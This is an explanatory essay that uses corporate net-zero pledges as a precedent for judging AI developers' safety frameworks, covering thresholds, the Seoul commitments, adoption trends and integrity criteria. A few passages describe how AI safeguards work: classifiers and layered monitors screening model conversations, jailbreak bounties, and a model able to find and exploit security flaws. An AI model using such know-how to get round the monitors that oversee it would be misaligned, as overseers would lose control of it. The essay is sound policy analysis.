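# Corporate Net-Zero Pledges as a Precedent for AI Safety Frameworks

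## What are net-zero pledges and AI safety frameworks, and why compare them?

A corporate net-zero pledge is a company's public promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions as far as it can by a stated year and to remove from the atmosphere as much as it still emits. An AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI sets out how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. In both cases a company makes a promise about its future conduct, largely on its own terms. Net-zero pledges have the longer record. They multiplied after the Paris Agreement of 2015, while Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released the first version of its framework in September 2023. Researchers have had time to count net-zero pledges, grade them and follow what became of them, and their findings can help in judging what AI safety frameworks are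 likely to achieve.

### A net-zero target in tonnes

The idea of net zero came from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, estimated that holding warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius would require the world to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 at the latest, and 197 nations endorsed a mid-century target in the Glasgow Climate Pact of 2021. These government commitments do not directly bind companies. In *Zeroing In On Net-Zero*, the legal scholars Esty and de Arriba-Sellier describe corporate pledges as "entirely voluntary" and find that most lack a clear definition. A pledge has no clear meaning until the company fills in the details.

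Halden Appliances, a fictional maker of washing machines, emits 40,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025 from the gas it burns in its factories and the diesel in its own lorries. These direct emissions are its scope 1. Power stations emit another 60,000 tonnes to produce the electricity it buys, and these emissions are its scope 2. Scope 3 covers the emissions of its suppliers and customers, which come from making its steel, shipping its goods and, above all, generating the electricity that households use to run its machines. These amount to 1.9 million tonnes, or 95 per cent of the total.

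Halden promises to halve its emissions by 2035, which is its interim target, and to cut them by 95 per cent by 2050, its long-term target. If every scope shrinks at the same rate, the pledge looks like this:

| Tonnes a year | 2025 (baseline) | 2035 (interim) | 2050 (long-term) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Scope 2 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Scope 3 | 1,900,000 | 950,000 | 95,000 |
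| Total | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Removals needed for net zero | | | 100,000 |

To be at net zero in 2050, Halden has to pay somebody to take 100,000 tonnes out of the air every year for as long as it goes on emitting them. After an informal survey of executives and policymakers, Esty and de Arriba-Sellier thought outsiders would want most industries to cut their emissions by about 95 per cent. For steel, cement and aviation, where emissions are harder to eliminate, they thought a cut of 60 to 80 per cent with rigorous offsetting might be seen as serious.

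Each figure in the table depends on a choice that the table doesn't show. If Halden had pledged only on scopes 1 and 2, it could announce net zero without cutting 95 per cent of its emissions. ExxonMobil's 2022 pledge covered only its own operations, although an oil company's customers produce far more emissions by burning its fuel. A company can also make its target look more ambitious by choosing a baseline year with high emissions. Suppose Halden emitted 2.5 million tonnes in 2019 and chose that year as its baseline. Halving its emissions would then mean reaching 1.25 million tonnes, only 37.5 per cent below today's level. Deadlines also vary between companies. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier worry that a distant deadline encourages procrastination, so they want interim targets as well.

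A company can buy carbon credits to cover the emissions it does not cut. A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of greenhouse gas that somebody else has avoided emitting or has removed from the air. The buyer counts it against its own emissions, which is known by the older term offsetting. Many credits pay for avoidance, as when a landowner leaves a forest standing or a developer builds a wind farm, on the theory that emissions would otherwise have been higher. A removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air and stores it, by growing trees or using machines that filter it out. Only a removal literally balances a tonne that the company still emits, and Esty and de Arriba-Sellier report that fewer than 5 per cent of offsets have demonstrably removed any carbon dioxide.

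The distinction matters well before 2050. Suppose that in 2035 Halden still emits 1.4 million tonnes and buys credits for 400,000. It could subtract the credits, report 1 million tonnes and declare its interim target met. Becker, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of the voluntary governance landscape for an urgent, high-integrity*, examined 36 voluntary standards and guidance documents, nearly all from 2015 to early 2024, and found that they broadly agree that companies should report credits separately from cuts in their own emissions. Under that rule, anyone could see that Halden had missed its target. The documents also converge on interim targets and on including scope 3, but they are vague or contradict one another on how a company should reduce its scope 3 emissions or phase out fossil fuels.

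### An AI safety framework by one of its thresholds

Developers cannot measure the danger of a model they have not built yet as companies measure emissions in tonnes, so AI safety frameworks rely on conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the organisation SaferAI, divides a complete framework into four parts. Under risk identification, the developer describes which dangers it looks for and how each could lead to harm. Under risk analysis and evaluation, it states how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that a model is approaching that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards: security against theft of the model, barriers to misuse, and evidence that the model itself is safe. Governance covers who makes decisions and who oversees the decision-makers.

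AI safety frameworks center on an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability, then its safeguards must have reached a stated strength. If the developer cannot make them that strong, it should pause development or release until it can. Stelling and colleagues measure frameworks against this ideal, and actual frameworks depart from it in places.

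Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a current example. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its first threshold concerns existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, such a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

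For models past that line, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections, after the "AI Safety Levels" of its earlier policies. The main barrier is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous material. In design plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) described classifiers that read both the user's request and the model's answer, and update their score as the model generates the answer. Cheaper models could then scan the conversations afterwards and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also employs testers to attack its own defences, and pays outsiders who find a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to ignore its restrictions. Security controls protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without these filters.

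Alongside its own plan, Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it, and it declines to commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It has therefore promised a set of safeguards here, but not the level of safety it expects them to produce. Halden's pledge, by contrast, fixes the result in tonnes and leaves the means open.

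OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company does not release it until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. In September 2026, Astra became the first model to reach "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

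### What companies promised in Seoul

Safety frameworks became an expectation for the industry at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

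The companies agreed that each framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and give specific examples. It would describe the company's safeguards and the procedure the company would follow if a model reached a threshold. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds. They also promised to assign staff and resources to the work, to be open about how they were carrying it out, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks and checking that the company follows its framework.

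The clause about halting is strong. Halden would miss its target if its emissions stayed high, but it never promised to stop making washing machines. Companies still have wide discretion in how they apply the clause. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and they assess whether the remaining risk is below those thresholds. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They may change their approach as long as they publish their reasons. The text contains no penalty for a company that publishes no framework.

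### What the two kinds of promise share

In both cases the company that makes the promise also writes it. Halden picks its own baseline, scopes and dates. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. According to its record of changes, Anthropic reviewed its first year and found that it had completed its latest round of model evaluations three days after the required three-month interval. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said was to avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. The delay was trivial and the reason may well be good, but Anthropic needed nobody's permission to loosen a rule it had missed.

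Companies can face pressure to make voluntary commitments. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, mocked corporate climate goals in 2020 as a "beauty competition". The following year an activist fund persuaded shareholders to elect three directors who favoured a change of course, and in 2022 the company announced its net-zero pledge. AI developers now face some legal requirements. Stelling and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act and to SB 53, a Californian statute that requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to 1 million dollars when they violate it. In the second International AI Safety Report, however, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still judged most initiatives for managing AI risk to be voluntary.

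Outsiders struggle to check either kind of promise. Verifying Halden's scope 3 figure would require data from steelworks, shipping lines and millions of households. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard, divides scope 3 into fifteen categories. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier cite research by the data firm MSCI suggesting that companies often cherry-pick the ones they report. Some companies estimate their emissions instead of measuring them.

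AI companies often run the relevant tests internally, on models that the public may not have seen. The public knows about Anthropic's late evaluations because Anthropic chose to disclose them. The wording of frameworks also makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to determine later whether it kept its word. Stelling and colleagues read twelve frameworks and found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" even for a step as serious as pausing development.

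Where no law applies, the first sanction for breaking a pledge is damage to the company's reputation. Esty and de Arriba-Sellier concede that a company can revise or abandon a net-zero pledge, but they expect it to face bad publicity, boycotts, investors who bet against its shares and, in some cases, lawsuits. Stelling and colleagues make a similar case for AI developers. They read the research as showing that these companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire or how regulators treat them. Both arguments depend on somebody noticing the failure. A company therefore risks less by breaking a vaguely worded promise, because it is harder to check.

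Companies also receive praise for their commitments well before they have to carry them out. On the day of the Seoul announcement, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) carried about two dozen welcoming statements from ministers, executives and researchers, although several of the signatories had not yet published their frameworks. Halden would get its publicity in 2025, but the large expenses, new factory equipment and cleaner steel, would come in the 2030s and 2040s, probably under different managers.

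Safety measures have now begun to slow AI developers' work and use up some of their computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes how the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of publication. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced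 models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

It is less certain that the frameworks caused these delays. OpenAI described its new approach as extending beyond its existing framework, and the incident alone might have forced it to delay. Anthropic had clarified in April 2026 that it was free to pause whether or not its policy required it to. A company can make a real sacrifice for safety for reasons other than its written promise. Similarly, if a manufacturer's emissions fall in a year when gas is expensive, the reason may be the price of gas rather than its net-zero pledge.

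### Two separate literatures

Comparing net-zero pledges with AI safety frameworks requires combining two bodies of work that developed around different problems. On the climate side, Esty and de Arriba-Sellier treat pledges as an emerging "soft law", a set of expectations that investors, campaigners and customers enforce in place of a government and that could become legal duties. Becker and colleagues study the rulebooks that tell companies how to make a good pledge. This work focuses on the promise itself, specifically how precise it is and who holds the company to it.

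Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, drew 65 criteria from established risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and assessed each framework against them. This is a sensible way to check whether a framework contains what a careful operator of dangerous technology would include. It is less useful for judging whether a company will keep a promise that it wrote itself and can rewrite, because airlines and nuclear operators need licences and answer to inspectors who can shut them down. A manufacturer with a net-zero target for 2050 is a closer precedent for that question.

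## How did net-zero pledges spread, and are AI safety frameworks spreading the same way?

Hardly any company had a net-zero target when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. By December 2020, 417 of the world's largest listed companies had one, and by September 2025 the number had risen to 1,245. Both counts come from Net Zero Tracker, a research consortium whose trained volunteers search the public documents of nearly 2,000 companies for a promise of net zero or something close to it, such as carbon neutrality. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit et al., 2025) found that companies were still adding targets despite a political backlash, though more slowly than before. Growth has since stopped, with 1,246 companies counted in Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026*, published in November 2026.

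The total grew by about 200 companies a year between the end of 2020 and 2024, by 101 over the next year, and then by one. Straub and colleagues attribute part of the increase of 101 to better data collection, particularly from non-English sources, so some of those companies may already have had targets. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) also found a steep rise, from 70 companies with a target in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024, out of 1,972. It used a commercial database and a sample weighted towards heavy emitters.

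The share of tracked companies with a net-zero target has levelled off at 64 per cent worldwide, but it varies widely by country. In 2025 nearly all large Japanese and British companies had a target, as did 84 per cent of those in the European Union. In the United States the share slipped from 52 per cent in 2025 to 51 per cent in 2026, while in China it rose from 23 to 28 per cent. Asia also started later. Trellis' *Most corporate net zero targets lack integrity, analysis finds* cites Takeshi Kuramochi, a climate policy researcher, as observing that new corporate commitments had already levelled off in North America and Europe by 2024 while they accelerated in Asia. Global growth therefore stopped while many companies still had no target. In 2026, 384 of the listed companies tracked had no emissions target of any kind, and a year earlier almost three quarters of such companies were based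 in China or the United States.

These figures include every pledge, whatever its content. Only 11 per cent of the companies with targets meet all seven of Net Zero Tracker's minimum criteria.

### Ten years of adoption dates

*The net zero wave* (2024), by the political scientists Jessica Green and Thomas Hale with Aldrich Arceo, provides the most direct evidence on how net-zero targets spread. It records when states and the world's largest listed companies adopted targets between 2015 and 2023. It also measures each target's robustness by whether the target followed procedural good practice, such as setting an interim target.

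They found that adoption by both states and companies closely followed international efforts to mobilise them, and stress the role of the United Nations climate process. One such effort was Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that asked companies to pledge net zero by 2050, publish a plan and set interim targets. According to Trellis' *The campaign that kick-started the net zero movement is shifting focus*, close to 1,000 businesses joined at its launch in 2020, the number more than doubled within a year, and 7,000 had signed up by 2022. In 2026, the same year that growth in Net Zero Tracker's count stopped, the organisers began folding the campaign into a wider UN programme on carrying out pledges. The end of recruitment may have contributed to the plateau, or the organisers may have stopped recruiting because most of the willing companies had already joined.

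Green, Hale and Arceo also found that companies, on average, set targets before countries did. Most companies were therefore not simply following a national target, although some may have been preparing for one they expected.

More surprisingly, they found no significant variation between sectors in when companies adopted targets or how robust the targets were. Reaching net zero costs an airline far more than it costs a software company. If companies had weighed that cost before pledging, software companies should have adopted targets earlier and made them more robust. The most likely explanation is that making a pledge cost little, regardless of what it would cost to keep, and that the campaigns reached all industries at about the same time.

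Over the period, companies increasingly set interim targets and included scope 3 emissions, but made no comparable progress on safeguards for offsets.

Countries that adopted net-zero targets early tended to have more robust targets from the start than late adopters, and Green, Hale and Arceo suggest that the late adopters' targets may be more symbolic. This finding covers only countries, and the nearest evidence on companies is mixed. Dietz and Hastreiter grouped companies by the year they announced a target and looked at what they did afterwards. Companies that announced in 2020 made the clearest progress on demanding management practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios. But in a smaller sample of about 200 of the largest emitters, emissions per unit of output fell significantly only among companies that announced in 2021 and 2022.

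*The net zero wave* is entirely descriptive. It shows that adoption rose when campaigns intensified, but companies that had already decided to pledge might have saved their announcements for a summit. Dietz and Hastreiter found slight evidence of this, since companies that announced in 2021, the year of the Glasgow climate summit, had begun to improve their more demanding practices the year before.

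### Why one company's pledge might lead to another's

Climate policy looks like a free-rider problem. Each company pays for its own emissions cuts while everyone shares the benefit, so each does best by leaving the work to others. Hale has argued that action can spread even while this problem remains unsolved, because a group of leaders can move first and change what the others want. He calls this "catalytic cooperation". *A "Conveyor Belt"?* (Hale, 2023) lists four ways this can happen, and Halden Appliances can illustrate each one.

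The first is learning. When a rival replaces its gas-fired ovens with electric ones and stays profitable, Halden's managers conclude that a target is achievable. The second is a shift in norms. Halden's investors, customers and staff come to expect a net-zero target from any respectable manufacturer, and they ask why Halden lacks one. The third is that complying gets cheaper as rules spread. Once Halden has built a system to count its emissions for one large retailer, it can satisfy the next at little extra expense. The fourth is political. Once Halden has paid for cleaner steel, it has a reason to lobby for a law that makes its competitors buy it too.

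Hale developed this list mainly to explain how voluntary standards might strengthen regulation, and he discloses that he took part in several of the initiatives he describes. The mechanisms are plausible, but Hale does not measure how much each contributes.

Organisational sociologists add a less flattering explanation. When managers are unsure what good practice is, they copy organisations that look successful, whether or not the practice works. A related idea is decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a policy on paper but changes little in practice. Decoupling helps to explain how a promise that sounds expensive to keep can spread quickly across very different companies, since those that don't intend to change what they do can promise almost anything.

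Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, looked for imitation in the climate reports of 828 companies listed in the United States. They used four language models trained on climate texts to sort the paragraphs about emissions and climate strategy by tone, commitment, specificity and type of target. They classed a company as committed if more than 40 per cent of its report's paragraphs expressed a commitment. By this measure 86.5 per cent of companies were committed, but more than half of the rest were also classed as having a net-zero target. The companies fell into ten groups, and some with quite different emissions described their climate plans in much the same way. Hassani and colleagues take this as a sign that companies mimic one another.

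The evidence for copying is weaker than that suggests. The researchers used one report per company, so they could not see who wrote something first. Companies that answer to the same regulators and use the same reporting guidelines will sound alike even if they don't read each other's reports. The labels are also open to doubt. The models labelled 76 per cent of the companies as having net-zero targets, whereas Net Zero Tracker's volunteers, reading documents one by one, found such targets at about half of large American companies. As the researchers describe their sorting rule, a report that mainly discusses ordinary reduction targets gets the label "net-zero", which may account for much of the gap. When the researchers call targets "decoupled" from tone, they are comparing one part of a report with another, whereas sociologists use the word for a gap between what a company reports and what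 it does.

Dietz and Hastreiter come closer to testing for that gap, because their data cover management practices as well as promises. They used 13 indicators, such as whether a board member is responsible for climate policy and whether the company sets an internal carbon price. Among companies in the same sector, each additional practice already in place was associated with a 2.7 percentage point higher chance of announcing a net-zero target the following year. This is evidence against the idea that targets are mainly a cover for companies that do nothing. After announcing a target, companies also did better than similar companies without one on the more demanding practices, but companies without targets caught up on basic ones, such as publishing a climate policy or disclosing scope 1 and 2 emissions. Hard practices seem to spread slowly, even though easy ones reach nearly all companies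 with or without a pledge.

A company that has changed nothing may still intend to keep its pledge. Dietz and Hastreiter point out that it may be waiting for cheaper technology or clearer government policy before it spends heavily. In the first few years after a pledge, it is hard to tell whether a company is waiting or bluffing.

### What would tell the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict a slow start followed by a rapid rise, so the growth curve alone is not enough to distinguish between them. They differ in who they predict will adopt, when, and after which events.

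| Explanation | What the records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Learning | Companies adopt after a similar company has cut emissions at a bearable cost, and an announcement alone has little effect |
| Pressure from peers and investors | Companies adopt after a large shareholder or customer demands it, and companies with the same shareholders adopt together even in different industries |
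| Lower costs once others comply | Adoption speeds up after a common standard appears, first among companies that already report under a similar one |
| New lobbies for common rules | Early adopters campaign for binding rules, and their rivals adopt where such rules look likely |
| Imitation | Companies follow the firms they compare themselves with, whatever results those firms had, and their wording converges |
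| Decoupling | Spending, equipment and management look the same after adoption as before, even many years later |

The evidence so far fits some rows better than others. *The net zero wave* shows no significant differences between industries, which counts against learning as the main driver, because targets should then have spread first in industries where a company had shown how to cut emissions. Targets also spread too fast between 2019 and 2024 for most companies to have watched a rival carry out a 30-year plan. The large differences between countries suggest pressure from investors, customers and governments, which is stronger in some places than in others. The plateau counts against a norm strong enough to bring in every company, because the pressure to conform should by now be greatest on the remaining third.

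Researchers can now test these predictions properly. In July 2026 Net Zero Tracker released a public record of the targets of more than 4,000 governments and companies since 2015. *Beyond the Snapshot* (Frances Green, 2026) describes it as a monthly series, so it can show whether a company announced its target before or after a shareholder vote, a new standard or a competitor's pledge. The first release covers only the targets, with indicators of their quality to follow, so for now researchers can see who adopted targets late but not whether they promised less than early adopters.

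### Twelve frameworks and one deadline

Safety frameworks began with a handful of companies, as net-zero pledges did. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies before the Seoul summit of May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The other signatories had until the Paris summit to produce theirs. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

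Many companies published their frameworks around that date. METR (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements*. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says the number more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. If the two counts cover the same companies, no more than five had a framework when the year began, and at least seven published one in the first three months. METR (2025) still counted twelve in December. Adoption jumped at a summit and then levelled off, much as net-zero adoption rose with UN campaigns, but the whole cycle for AI frameworks took about two years.

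When METR counted in December, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, four of them after the summit. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

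Twelve of the 20 AI companies that promised to publish a safety framework did so. That 60 per cent is close to the 64 per cent of large companies with a net-zero target only by coincidence. The AI figure measures how many companies kept a promise, whereas most companies on Net Zero Tracker's list never promised to set a target.

METR's list dates from December 2025, and no later count covers all the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework by then, and neither did Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, two large Chinese developers that never signed in Seoul. The institute urged Mistral to publish a full framework.

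This is the same geographical gap as in climate, but wider. A little over a quarter of large Chinese companies have a net-zero target, whereas none of the three Chinese signatories on METR's list had published a framework. Some Chinese frameworks may have been overlooked because of language, since Net Zero Tracker found more Asian targets once it searched harder in Asian languages. That is unlikely for Z.ai, which answered the institute's survey.

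Any further growth in the number of AI safety frameworks will be harder to interpret, because a company that publishes its first one in 2027 may simply be obeying the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for a published safety framework, as SB 53 does. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

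Anthropic's role in this legislation seems to fit one of Hale's mechanisms, in which early adopters lobby for rules that put the same burden on their competitors. Anthropic, the first company with a framework, proposed to lawmakers that the largest developers be required to disclose their safety practices. CSIS notes that it published the proposal while American states were debating their bills. This does not show that such lobbying led the other eleven companies to publish frameworks, since most did so before any of these laws passed.

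It is harder to show that AI companies copied one another. Their frameworks are similar, but as with the climate reports, the similarity could come from a shared template. The Seoul commitments specified what every signatory's framework should include, and METR offers example drafts to companies that want them.

### Are the later frameworks thinner?

METR's December edition allows a rough test. It records which of nine elements each framework contains, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. The three companies that had policies before Seoul have all nine elements. The nine companies that followed average 6.9 elements, ranging from four at Cohere to nine at Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

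The tally is limited evidence that latecomers promise less, the pattern Green, Hale and Arceo found among countries. METR first drew up its list of common elements in 2024 from what the three early policies shared, so those three were bound to score well. The tally also records only whether an element is present, so a firm rule to halt development counts the same as a vague one.

The Future of Life Institute's grades show the same pattern. Its reviewers gave the three early companies' frameworks between B− and C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D, though this adds only two latecomers to the comparison.

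The frameworks' contents show a clearer pattern than their dates. All twelve include measures to prevent misuse after release, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Only eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven include a commitment to test models in a way that draws out their full abilities. Climate practices followed the same pattern, with board oversight and basic disclosure becoming common while internal carbon prices remained rare.

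The numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Six of the twelve frameworks have all nine elements. If those six top scores were assigned to companies at random, all three early companies would get one about one time in eleven. Researchers would not normally treat a one-in-eleven chance as evidence of a real difference, even if METR had drawn up its list without looking at the early policies.

Timing is also hard to separate from other differences between the companies. The three early publishers were among the leading developers of the most capable models, with large safety teams and the most reason to expect dangerous abilities soon. Cohere and Nvidia may have thinner frameworks because they published late, or because they saw less danger in their own models. Twelve companies are too few to hold one factor constant while varying the other. The twelve also did not decide independently.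 Most of them were responding to the same request from the same summit, so for some purposes they are closer to one case than to twelve.

Climate researchers have far more data and still struggle to tell whether targets reduce emissions. Dietz and Hastreiter used a matched sample of 906 companies to compare those with targets to similar ones without, but their estimates were too imprecise to distinguish a modest cut in emissions from none.

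## What separates a serious pledge from an empty one?

A pledge may take years to affect a company's emissions, if it ever does. But anyone can check on the day it is announced whether it has the parts it would need to work, such as a deadline, a plan and a statement of which emissions it covers. These parts are called integrity criteria. Since 2020, campaigners, UN advisers and standard-setters have drawn up lists of them that largely overlap, and few companies meet every item.

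### Where the criteria came from

Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign launched in June 2020, required each member to pledge net zero, plan how to get there, proceed at once and publish its progress at least once a year. Its organisers called these four steps the "starting line" and kept a separate list of more demanding "leadership practices". *Net Zero Stocktake 2022* (Hans, Kuramochi et al., 2022) describes the four steps as the bare minimum for a company starting the process.

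The organisers raised that minimum in June 2022, after a consultation that drew more than 200 comments, according to edie's *Race to Zero toughens up membership criteria*. Under Race to Zero's *Starting Line and Leadership Practices 3.0* (2022), a company's target must cover all greenhouse gases and all three scopes. Within a year of joining, the company must publish a plan with actions for the next 12 months, the next two to three years and the period to 2030. A fifth P, persuade, requires members to align their lobbying with the campaign's goals. An expert panel reviewed the networks through which companies joined, and each network, rather than the organisers, had to check its own members.

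In March 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-Level Expert Group, chaired by former Canadian environment minister Catherine McKenna, to define a credible net-zero pledge. Its report, *Integrity Matters* (2022), came out that November with ten recommendations. Under them, a company may not count carbon credits towards its interim targets, claim to be net zero while investing in new fossil fuel supply, or lobby against ambitious climate policy. It also may not rely on cutting emissions per unit of output. If Halden Appliances halved the emissions behind each washing machine but sold twice as many machines, it would emit as much as before.

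The group also defines a company as "net zero aligned" only while it is meeting its interim targets, and an independent body has to confirm that it is.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards for industry worldwide, issued its *Net Zero Guidelines* in the same year. Becker and colleagues describe guidelines as flexible advice on best practice, and a standard as a minimum set of practices that an auditor can check. By early 2026 ISO was turning its guidelines into a standard.

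These documents agree more on what a pledge should contain than on how strict it should be. Of the 36 that Becker and colleagues reviewed, 28 recommend a "science-based" target, meaning one in line with a scientific scenario for limiting global warming. Only half of those 28 name the scenarios a company should use.

### Eight criteria and the loopholes they close

Net Zero Tracker draws on all three sources to assess corporate targets. Straub and colleagues list eight criteria, each of which rules out a way of making a pledge that requires nothing of the company.

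| Criterion | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|
| The company has formally adopted the target | The chief executive mentions net zero in a speech, and the company later calls it an idea under discussion |
| The target year is 2050 or earlier | The company promises net zero "in time", or by 2080 |
| The company has an interim target for cutting emissions | Today's managers leave all the cuts to their successors |
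| A published plan covers both the interim and the long-term target | The company announces a goal without knowing how to reach it |
| The company reports on its actions and results every year | The company falls behind, and outsiders find out only at the deadline |
| The company defines how it will use carbon credits, with any conditions | The company quietly buys cheap credits instead of cutting emissions |
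| The target covers all greenhouse gases | A dairy company promises zero carbon dioxide and ignores the methane from its cows |
| The target covers scopes 1, 2 and 3 | Halden counts its factories and electricity and leaves out 95 per cent of its emissions |

Net Zero Tracker waives the 2050 deadline for companies based outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on grounds of fairness.

Many companies left some of these loopholes open in 2022. Of the 702 companies with targets, only about half had written their targets into a strategy document or annual report, and nearly 60 per cent did not say whether they would use carbon credits.

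A pledge that does well on one criterion can be weak because of another. A company with an early target year, for example, may be relying on offsets to meet it. Hans and colleagues found that 57 per cent of companies aiming for net zero by 2030 planned to use offsets, compared with 35 per cent of those aiming for the 2040s. Of the 28 companies that claimed to have reached net zero already, 23 relied openly on offsets, and the researchers could not establish what the other five had done. A company can declare net zero as soon as it buys enough offset credits, so its target year means little until it says how it will use them.

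### Did pledges improve, or did the list change?

Net Zero Tracker's published pass rates seem to collapse after 2022 and then recover.

| Date | Companies meeting the four starting-line steps | Companies meeting a longer list |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 26% (110 of 417) | 3% (11 of 417) |
| June 2022 | 35% (248 of 702) | 3% (23 of 702) |
| 2024 | | 5% |
| 2025 | | 7% (90 of 1,245) |
| 2026 | | 11% (about 137 of 1,246) |

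The drop from 35 per cent to 5 per cent comes from comparing two different tests. In 2022 Hans and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which required companies to cover all three scopes and use credits only as a last resort, and the pass rate fell to 3 per cent. Later editions report results only for a longer list of criteria, and the pass rate on that list has risen each time.

Even the longer lists differ in how they treat credits. The 2022 test limited how companies could use them, while the current criterion only requires companies to define that use. Some of the rise from 3 to 5 per cent may therefore reflect an easier test. The 2024 figure is also slightly uncertain, because the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford puts the number of passing companies that year at 45, which would be 4 per cent of the total.

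Net Zero Tracker reports that 11 per cent of companies meet "all seven" criteria in 2026, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The increase is probably not the result of dropping a criterion in 2026, although Straub and colleagues list eight in the text of the 2025 edition. Their chart of company results in that edition already leaves out coverage of scopes and gives a total for "all seven criteria".

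It is less clear whether scopes count towards either figure. Net Zero Tracker may have included them in the criterion on greenhouse gases, or it may have left them out of the total. This matters because in 2022 only 38 per cent of companies with a target included all their scope 3 emissions. If scopes don't count, some of the companies that pass today have pledges that leave out most of their emissions.

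The trend is clearer when measured by a single criterion. The share of companies with a target that had published a plan rose from close to 60 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in 2026.

### How an all-or-nothing test works

A pass rate of 11 per cent sounds as if nearly nine pledges in ten were worthless. Some arithmetic shows why that doesn't follow.

Suppose there are eight criteria, that 75 per cent of companies meet any given one, and that meeting one makes a company neither more nor less likely to meet another. Each criterion eliminates a quarter of the companies that met all the previous ones, so about 10 per cent (0.75⁸) meet all eight. Yet the average company meets six, and about two thirds of companies meet six or more.

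The pass rate depends heavily on the number of criteria. With the same companies and only four criteria, 32 per cent would pass, close to the real figure of 35 per cent in 2022. With seven criteria, 13 per cent would pass, which is a third more than with eight, even though no company had changed its pledge.

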